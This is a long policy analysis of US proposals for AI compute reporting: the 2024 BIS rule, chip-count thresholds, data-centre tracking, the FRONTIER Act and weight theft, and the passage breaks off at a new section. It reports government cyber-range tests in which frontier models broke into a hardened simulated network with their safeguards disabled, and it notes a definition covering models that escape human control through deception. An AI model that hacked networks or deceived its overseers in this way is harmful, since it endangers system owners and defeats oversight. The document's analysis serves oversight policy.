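# National-security arguments for domestic AI compute reporting

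## What domestic compute reporting is

Domestic compute reporting is a legal duty on companies in the United States to tell the federal government how much AI computing power they own, where it is, who uses it and which models they train on it. No general federal duty of this kind is in force. The Commerce Department came closest to imposing one in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs American export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports from the companies that train the largest AI models or own the largest groups of AI chips. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

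Some advocates of AI oversight now promote compute reporting to legislators who worry most about China. They argue that the reports would show the government where the strongest AI is, expose theft and smuggling, and help officials decide which exports to allow. Whether they are right depends in large part on what companies would have to report, which has varied across proposals.

### Chips, weights and export controls

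"Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI model. Engineers measure total work in operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and capacity in operations per second. A training run, the weeks or months in which a model learns from data, requires a certain number of operations, and a data center's capacity determines how fast it can perform them. The numbers are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten. The number that matters most in American policy is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

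The work runs on specialized chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A single H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago, would take roughly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers therefore link tens or hundreds of thousands of chips into a cluster, using very fast network connections so that all the chips can work on one problem.

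A training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Weights and chips pose different security problems. A thief can copy weights over a network and leave the original in place, whereas someone has to ship a chip, and a buyer can be caught with it.

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell or send abroad. For AI, they aim mostly at chips and mostly at China. Freifeld reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the Biden administration had spent four years trying to restrict China's access to advanced chips and keep America ahead. The last part of that effort, a BIS rule of January 13, 2025, reached far beyond China. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), buyers outside the closest allies who lacked a special security status could still purchase the equivalent of up to 50,000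 advanced GPUs per country. The rule also required a license to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

### Why hawks treat exports and home differently

A China hawk is a legislator or analyst who treats competition with China as a leading security problem and favors strict limits on the technology that reaches China. Many members of Congress want such limits. On September 9, 2024, the House passed twelve bills to counter perceived threats from China, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*. The Commerce Department announced its reporting proposal the same day.

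Many hawks who support export controls nonetheless dislike oversight of AI companies at home. The two positions are consistent if America's safety depends on its lead in AI, because export controls slow its rival while domestic obligations would slow its own developers. Similar reasoning seems to have driven the 2025 repeal of the 2023 executive order on AI safety. Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* attributes the repeal to competition with China and to complaints from parts of the industry that the order's obligations could stifle American innovation.

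Biden's officials had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industrial supply for national defense. Some Republicans in Congress also objected to this legal basis, calling it a flawed application of the law, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI oversight. A legislator with this objection could still accept the reports themselves and vote for a statute that explicitly requires them.

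The Trump administration's dislike of burdens on American firms can extend to export controls as well as domestic rules. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a planned rule on AI chip exports. A week earlier, Commerce had said that it would not repeat Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, though people who knew the draft rule told Freifeld that it also looked quite burdensome. In the week of the repeal, lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) saw one possible exception to this dislike of burdens. They wrote that keeping the inner workings of the next frontier models away from foreign adversaries "may be a rare area of common ground". The security case for compute reporting relies on that possible agreement.

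### Five kinds of report

"Compute reporting" loosely refers to duties that fall on different companies at different times, so a legislator can support one and oppose the rest.

| Kind | Who files | What the filer states | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer report | A company that trains a large model or plans to | Training plans, who holds the weights, security measures, results of safety tests | On a fixed schedule, often before training starts |
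| Cluster report | The owner of a large group of linked AI chips | That the cluster exists, where it is, its total computing power | On acquiring the chips, then on a schedule |
| Customer report | A cloud company that rents out computing power | Who the customer is, and any large training run or suspicious use | When a customer signs up or starts such a run |
| Chip-transfer record | A seller, reseller or holder of advanced chips | Who bought, resold or moved the chips | At each sale or move |
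| Incident report | Usually the developer | What happened, such as unauthorized access to weights | Within a set time after the event |

One company's activities can trigger several kinds of report. Suppose a company buys 50,000 current chips from a reseller. The sale goes into a chip-transfer record. When the company connects the chips in Ohio, it files a cluster report. It rents half of them to a firm in Singapore, which requires a customer report, and trains its own model on the other half, which requires a developer report. If an outsider copies that model's weights, the company must also file an incident report.

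An official with only the cluster report would know that there is a very large cluster in Ohio, but not that a customer from Singapore is renting it. The developer report alone would tell the official how the company protects its model weights, but the official would not learn of a break-in until the next filing, if then. This matters for the benefits advocates promise, because evidence of smuggling, theft and foreign use appears in different filings.

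The kinds of report differ in timing as much as in content. Developer and cluster reports may cover plans, but an incident report can only cover something that has already happened, and only if somebody noticed it. Biden's order also told Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who tried to train large models on American hardware, and a company can file this kind of customer report while the training run is still going.

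The chip-transfer record is closest to what the Trump administration has endorsed. The White House's AI Action Plan called for checks on where chips are and for stronger monitoring of diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to barred buyers, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. Developer reports are furthest from what the administration has endorsed, but they were central to the only detailed scheme the federal government has produced.

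### The proposed rule of September 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of reports. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, were to report on their training activities, who owned and held the models' weights, their physical and digital security, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power.

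The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights), worked across a wide range of contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

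BIS first gathered the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. On September 11, it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to make the collection permanent. The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information, reports and records from "any person" for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS has long used this power to conduct industrial-base surveys of companies in defense-related sectors, covering matters such as supply chains, research spending and competition. Alan Estevez, then the Under Secretary leading BIS, presented the AI reports as a continuation of that practice in the press release announcing the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting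 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

Because of this route, BIS had to connect every question it wanted to ask with national defense. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. Makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software already use AI, and other countries are working dual-use models into their defenses. The government must therefore know how many American companies build such models, or own the hardware to build them, so that it can judge whether to stimulate development.
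2. An unreliable model is dangerous in a weapon or a sensor, so the government must know how developers train and test their models.
3. Hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces rely, so the government must know how developers protect it.
4. Adversaries or terrorists might use the models against the United States, so the government must know what dangerous abilities developers have found, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse are adequate.

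The first step fits the statute well, since an industrial-base survey counts producers. The fourth fits less well. Whether a chatbot can help an amateur with a pathogen bears on homeland security, which the Act's definition of national defense includes, but it has little to do with what industry can supply, so critics had some reason to think the law a poor fit. Few of the arguments later made to hawks appear here. Theft by foreign adversaries comes up once, in the fourth step. BIS did not present the reports as a way to catch chip smugglers or set export policy, although it is responsible for both.

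#### The two triggers

Under the proposal a company had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations; or
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines are "transitively connected" by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

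"Transitively" means that machines can be linked through other machines. If A connects to B, and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct cable between them. The networking condition excludes a warehouse of chips that cannot work together on one model. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and BIS left those models for a separate survey.

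The training trigger was based on the amount of computation in a training run, regardless of the hardware used, while the cluster trigger was based on a cluster's computing capacity, regardless of its use. A cluster used only to answer users' questions would therefore still have been reportable. BIS defined training to include both the initial learning from data and later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from feedback. It did not say whether the two phases count as a single run, which would determine whether the developer of a model near the threshold had to report.

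The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons": American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. It would therefore have covered an American company's data center in Malaysia. A company in Shanghai that rented chips in Texas would not have been a covered person. The American owner of the chips would have reported the cluster but would have had no express duty to name the tenant.

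#### Filing

Companies first notified BIS by email. Notices were due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each covered the next six months, so a notice sent on April 15 had to include everything the company planned up to October 15. BIS would then send substantive questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

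The questions had to cover four topics: training activities and how the company protects them against sophisticated threats; who owns and holds the weights, and how the company guards them; red-team results and what the company did about them; and anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security. All four concern models, and the list does not mention the location or size of a cluster, although the order required owners to report both. BIS would presumably have asked for them under the wording that let it go beyond the listed topics.

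A company that dropped below the thresholds had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop filing until it had something to report. The answers were confidential because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

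### What became of it

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. A freeze on pending regulations the same day stopped BIS from finishing the reporting rule, and the companion proposal on cloud customers also stalled. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to look for actions taken under the revoked order that might obstruct the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged at the time that the reporting rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form, and BIS never issued a final version. The government therefore got only one round of answers from the effort, in the January 2024 survey, before most of today's large clusters existed.

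No federal statute or regulation had replaced the rule by early December 2026. A bill that House members introduced in June would require developers of frontier models to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from advanced developers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

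Senators were working on two AI proposals in the same month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) was the first to report a proposal from another group of senators, which would set disclosure requirements for certain AI companies and have the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, enforce them. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

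Most of these proposals, like the developer report or the incident report, cover what a model can do or what has gone wrong with it. The cluster report's subject, who owns chips and where they are, has become less prominent.

### What the thresholds mean in chips

The two triggers look abstract, but turning them into hardware takes only division. According to the data sheet from NVIDIA (2024), an H100 reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format long common in AI training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that the software has set to zero. BIS excluded the shortcut from its count, and without it the rate halves to 1,000 trillion, or 10^15. The cluster trigger then works out as

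10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. With 40% utilization, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 100,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The time to reach the training trigger is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The cluster and training triggers are matched in scale, since a cluster just large enough to report can complete in a month a training run just large enough to report. Each trigger can also catch some cases that the other misses. An owner of 20,000 H100s falls far below the cluster trigger but could still pass 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The training trigger would catch that run, but only if the company disclosed its plan.

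#### Newer chips

The H100 is no longer the right unit for counting chips. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while its successor, the B300, brought in most of it. Nvidia sells that generation, called Blackwell Ultra, in racks of 72 chips under the name GB300. NVIDIA's specifications give 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack at 16 bits. Lockwood's technical notes, which separate the figures with and without sparsity, put a single chip at 2.5 × 10^15 without it. At that speed, the cluster trigger falls to 40,000 chips, or about 560 racks. Each chip has a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, which meets the condition of 300 gigabits per second.

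NVIDIA's Rubin chip, the generation now entering full production, performs 4 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to the company, so 25,000 chips are enough to reach the reporting threshold of 10^20. NVIDIA also describes an example 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which would reach 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. At the same power per chip, the threshold now corresponds to a little over 60 megawatts.

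There is a complication that BIS did not settle. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and developers increasingly train in such formats. The proposal refers to the theoretical maximum "for AI training" and names no format, and the choice changes the count a great deal:

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit rate, without sparsity (operations per second) | Chips to reach 10^20 | 8-bit rate, without sparsity | Chips to reach 10^20 |
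|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
| Rubin | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 17.5 × 10^15 | about 5,700 |

For Rubin, Nvidia lists a training rate of 35 × 10^15 operations per second in a 4-bit format. On the most literal reading of "theoretical maximum", fewer than 3,000 chips in 40 racks would be a reportable cluster. Many companies that nobody had in mind in 2024 could afford that. BIS intended to update the thresholds as technology advanced, but any statute that set the threshold at 10^20 without specifying a number format, or without a way to revise it, would have the same problem.

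#### Today's largest sites

When BIS made its proposal, the trigger was at the level of the largest systems that existed. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers and measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100. In September 2024, the largest site on its list was Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at about 100,000 H100 equivalents. BIS said the training trigger exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

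The record has since doubled every seven months. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, another SpaceXAI site, would have 1.1 million H100 equivalents from July, and that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would each have about a million by November. A million is ten times the cluster trigger. At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 operations in just under three days.

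The order changes when the sites are ranked by electrical power, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and Abilene with 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its estimates of computing capacity also change. An earlier Epoch AI publication, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026.

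The same projections put more than 25 American sites above 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of November 2026. The list shows only eight owners for these sites: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly train on other companies' chips, would add to the number of companies filing, but the total would probably stay within the range of zero to 15 that BIS gave in 2024, at least if officials counted in 16-bit operations. However, the amount each company would have to report has grown.

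One site can contain several clusters. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network joins them. An owner could have several times the reporting threshold of 10^20 on one campus and have nothing to report, if the buildings were separate clusters that each stayed below it.

Clusters that span several data centers are becoming common. Shilov (2026) reported in November, in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, that clusters of more than 100,000 chips need more power and cooling than any one location can supply, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions. Under the 2024 wording, two campuses several states apart would form a single cluster if the link between them were fast enough and counted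 as "data center networking", which BIS did not define.

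## Knowing where frontier AI capability sits

The broadest security argument for compute reporting is that the American government should know who in the country has the most powerful AI. It has four premises:

1. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, matter to national defense.
2. The government does not reliably know who has them.
3. Computing power shows who has them, or who soon will.
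4. Officials would act on the knowledge.

Evidence from the last months of 2026 makes the premise about defense hard to dispute. The other premises are only partly true, and their weaknesses affect what information a reporting law would have to require.

### What the newest models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). On December 1, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy.

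Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak path for models to find. This time they planted none and followed many network defense best practices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

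The location of frontier capability matters because the two Astra models are better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical", its rating for both Astra models. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An official who knows only who has models like GPT-5.6 Sol therefore knows little about who could break into a well-defended network.

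The test had limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. The missing safeguards matter least for this argument, because a developer's own staff or a thief who has the weights can run a model without them. The missing defenders matter more, because a military network has people watching for intruders, and Zero Energy did not test whether defenders would have caught the models.

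### What the government already learns

American officials get most of what they know about frontier models from the companies, through agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models before their public release. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

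President Trump added a second voluntary channel in June with an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration settled the details of its hacking tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official would not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The administration then kept the framework from the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

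Officials can learn from testing what a model can do, which they can't learn by counting chips, but a company has to agree to the tests. Meta is not on the CSIS list, although Epoch AI expected its Prometheus site to be among the largest in the country by November. The tests also come shortly before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. If a company doesn't intend to release a model, testers may never get access to it under the agreements.

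That exception is growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who gave no measure of the gap. Some public evidence supports its existence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

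Companies disclose some of this themselves. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in an August risk report. The company said its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. It also said the model was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Three months later, Mills' sources described recent breakthroughs that had shocked researchers. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can train a much better model in three months. But an official relying on the August report would still have had the wrong idea by November, and nothing obliged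 Anthropic to correct it.

#### Tracking data centers from outside

Anyone with satellite images can find the largest AI data centers. These sites need so much cooling that a lot of the equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the visible cooling units, then works out how many chips that power could supply.

Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are rough but useful. Their margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts likely has between about 71 and 140. That would power roughly 29,000 to 56,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. For a site this visible, replacing the estimate with a count from a cluster report would be a modest gain.

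Reporting helps more with facts that images of a building cannot show, such as who rents the chips inside or what they are training. Smaller clusters are also easier to miss. A cluster of Rubin chips can reach the BIS threshold on about 6% of the power Epoch AI estimates for the largest American site, so it could occupy part of a data center that also serves other customers.

Officials can name the leading AI companies, find their main sites and test many of their models before release, so the claim that the government does not know who has frontier AI is too strong. But officials cannot count on learning what those companies have trained and kept to themselves, or whether a less prominent company has trained a comparable model on rented chips.

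### Whether compute is a good guide to capability

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued in 2024 that BIS was wrong to base its reporting threshold on computing power. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* accept that information about the industry would help the government understand the country's AI capabilities and weak points. But the center argued that a model trained with enormous computing power may pose little danger, and that a better-designed model may pose far more while needing less computing power. It wanted BIS to set thresholds for performance and revise them as models improved. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was already drafting guidelines that assessed risk by capability.

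The objection gets stronger over time because developers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same performance with fewer operations. For example, if the number of operations needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, and a company could train a model with it while staying well below the 2024 threshold. Chaudhry (2024) acknowledged this trend in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, which supported the BIS rule on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

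A fixed compute threshold is much better at helping officials find the strongest models than at helping them find everyone who can do something dangerous. The leading companies also use better algorithms and generally add more chips, so the largest training runs should still produce most of the strongest models. But hacking into a network like Zero Energy was a new capability in 2026, and if it becomes cheap to train a model that can do it, the number of companies with such a model could grow without any of them crossing the threshold.

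Compute used after the initial training makes the count even harder. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, and BIS did not settle whether that work belonged to the same run. They also use existing models to write training data for new ones, as Anthropic does with Model 2, and the operations used to produce that data are not part of any training run of the new model. Running a finished model also takes compute. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for roughly 6,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. How much a company can use such a model depends on the chips it has available to run it, which a cluster report would cover but a report triggered by training would not.

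#### Why compute comes first

Supporters of compute reporting can accept most of these points and still argue that it gives the government earlier notice. A performance threshold can't be applied until a developer has trained a model and tested it well enough to know that reporting is required. Chips are visible much earlier, because a company has to order them, find a building with enough power and plan the run before training begins. Under the BIS proposal, the company would also have notified the government of activities planned for the next six months.

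Performance tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer", Constantin reports, but both Astra models beat it the first time AISI tested them. The range still distinguishes them from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can no longer show which of two models that both beat it is more capable, except by how quickly or cheaply each one finishes. A law that tied reporting to performance would need someone to build new tests every few months.

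The 2024 proposal used both approaches, for different purposes. Computing power determined which companies had to report, and their reports had to include red-team results. The Center for Data Innovation's objection is a much stronger argument against using compute to decide who reports than against what BIS planned to ask them. It may be most useful as a reason to add a second trigger, requiring companies to report dangerous abilities they find in smaller models.

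The center also raised a problem that neither trigger solves. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights, but many people in several countries may contribute to an open-source model. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them possesses the model, and no domestic report can show where all the copies are.

#### A registry of chips

Chaudhry proposed going further than BIS, with a registry that would list every chip in every large cluster in the United States. Chaudhry reasoned that anyone with enough hardware could become a frontier developer, even if they hadn't started training anything. The proposal used the definition of a large cluster from Biden's order: machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with the same capacity threshold as in the BIS proposal. A site with a million H100 equivalents would have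 about 400,000 entries if all its chips were Blackwell Ultras.

Several companies would supply the information:

- chip makers would report large purchases and identify the buyers;
- buyers would report their own purchases, and resales where significant numbers of chips changed hands;
- data centers would report the type and number of their chips and their total computing power;
- developers would report which hardware they had used for each large training run.

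The proposal's main strength is the overlap between developers' and data centers' reports. If a developer reports training on 20,000 chips and the data center reports renting it 60,000, an official can ask about the difference. A scheme in which only one party reports, like the developer report, gives the official nothing to compare. However, the registry would not record what a model can do, and its definition leaves out clusters that span several data centers.

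### The FRONTIER Act as a test

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill now before Congress, shows how much visibility a reporting law can provide without requiring companies to report on their chips. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports from three tiers of company. The financial tests for these tiers apply to a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

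| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model when deploying it; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
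| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent organization, which reports at least every six months |

The bill settles one question that BIS left open by counting the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not mention the operations used to produce training data. It also lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, although the threshold would need to be lowered if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

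#### What registration would reveal

A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The statement gives the company's names, its main address, all its US offices and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, although securities law already makes most investors with more than 5% declare their stakes. The company must renew the statement every year, and sooner if its details change or a frontier model changes hands.

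This would help an official find out whether a foreign investor had bought into an AI company, but not where the company's computing power was. The company does not have to state how many chips it uses, which data centers they are in, or how many frontier models it has trained. Officials probably could not require these details themselves. The bill allows the Under Secretary to require further information by regulation for incident reports, but for the registry it mentions only the "form and manner" of the statement.

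The quarterly summaries would help more. Every three months, or on another schedule that the Under Secretary accepts, a large developer would have to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks from the frontier models it uses internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. The duty would apply whether or not the company plans to release the model. Anthropic would have had to take Model 2 into account, and to keep doing so as stronger models replaced it.

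The summaries still have gaps. The company writes them from its own assessment, and the bill does not require it to list its models or say how much computing power they took. It can leave out a model that is still in training and not yet used within the company. For very large developers, the independent organization can partly fill these gaps by demanding records and access to systems, including for internally used models. It could find out how many chips a company has, but its report to the Under Secretary would not have to include the number.

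#### A lab with money and no product

The hardest case for the bill is a company that trains frontier models and sells nothing. Suppose a lab has raised $5 billion from investors, plans to release no product for years, and rents 50,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second, so the lab passes 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

That makes the lab a frontier developer, but the duties of that tier hardly affect it. The public report is due only when a developer deploys a model by making it available to others, which does not include giving it to an outside group mainly for evaluation or further development. The lab must report a theft of its weights or a loss of control, but it has nothing to file if no such incident occurs. Registration and the quarterly summaries apply only to large developers, and the lab does not qualify without $50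 million in revenue, however much it spends.

There may be an accidental exception, because the bill's definitions do not specify what "gross revenues" includes. If interest counts, an average bank balance of $500 million at 4% would earn the lab $60 million over three years and make it a large developer. Whether the government learned of a frontier model could then depend on how the lab invested its cash.

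Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, the lab would have had to notify BIS before the run started, provided it had planned the run in time. If the chips formed a single cluster, their owner would also have had to report, since their combined capacity is 1.25 × 10^20 operations per second. Under Chaudhry's registry, the chip maker and the data center would both have filed as well. Officials would know the lab exists even without these reports, because a $5 billion investment would attract attention. But under the FRONTIER Act they would have no sign that it had trained a frontier model. Requiring every frontier developer to register, and to state where it trains and on how many chips, would supply most of the missing information.

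### Whether officials would act

In June 2026 the government showed that it can act quickly on news of a dangerous ability, even under an administration committed to deregulation. In April, the American company Anthropic had given a limited group access to Mythos and reported that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive about two months later, on June 12, that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and the related Fable.

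The case supports the claim that officials would act, but it offers little support for compute reporting in particular. Officials reacted to what Mythos could do, which they knew because Anthropic had announced it publicly. A filing showing that Anthropic had used 10^26 operations would not have led to the same order. At most, it would have prompted someone to request a test, so its value depends on whether the government has people who can request one and understand the results.

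In the autumn, the US AI testing center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the President's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help run the center. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House connection has raised concerns about the center's independence.

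These changes could strengthen or weaken the visibility argument. An analyst who reports to the National Cyber Director may find it easier to get a warning to someone who can use it. But a center with few staff would have trouble following up on a dozen quarterly filings, and companies may be less candid if they expect political appointees to see their answers. Britain has a simpler arrangement. AISI ran the Zero Energy test, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on network defense, told organizations to reassess their resilience.

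The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would extend to labs with no revenue, but the Secretary would have little basis for such a finding if the developer had never been required to disclose the model.

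## Detecting theft of model weights

A company could file every report that the FRONTIER Act would require and still have its best model stolen by a foreign government. The argument for requiring companies to report such thefts is that China wants American AI enough to steal it, American labs cannot keep a determined state out, and officials could respond usefully if they were told. Of the security arguments for reporting, this one should appeal most to China hawks, because a stolen model would immediately give China what export controls aim to deny it.

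In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) argues that China has mixed motives for stealing model weights. Chinese developers compete mainly for wide adoption, with free models good enough for many uses, and Beijing blocks American AI services and may fear depending on them. But the leading models now help with hacking, and Anthropic shared its Mythos model with only a limited group, so a Chinese agency that wanted to test it would have to steal it. The labs also hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws, which are also a target.

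### Weights, training secrets and answers

People who make this argument often use "theft" for three different losses, which leave different traces.

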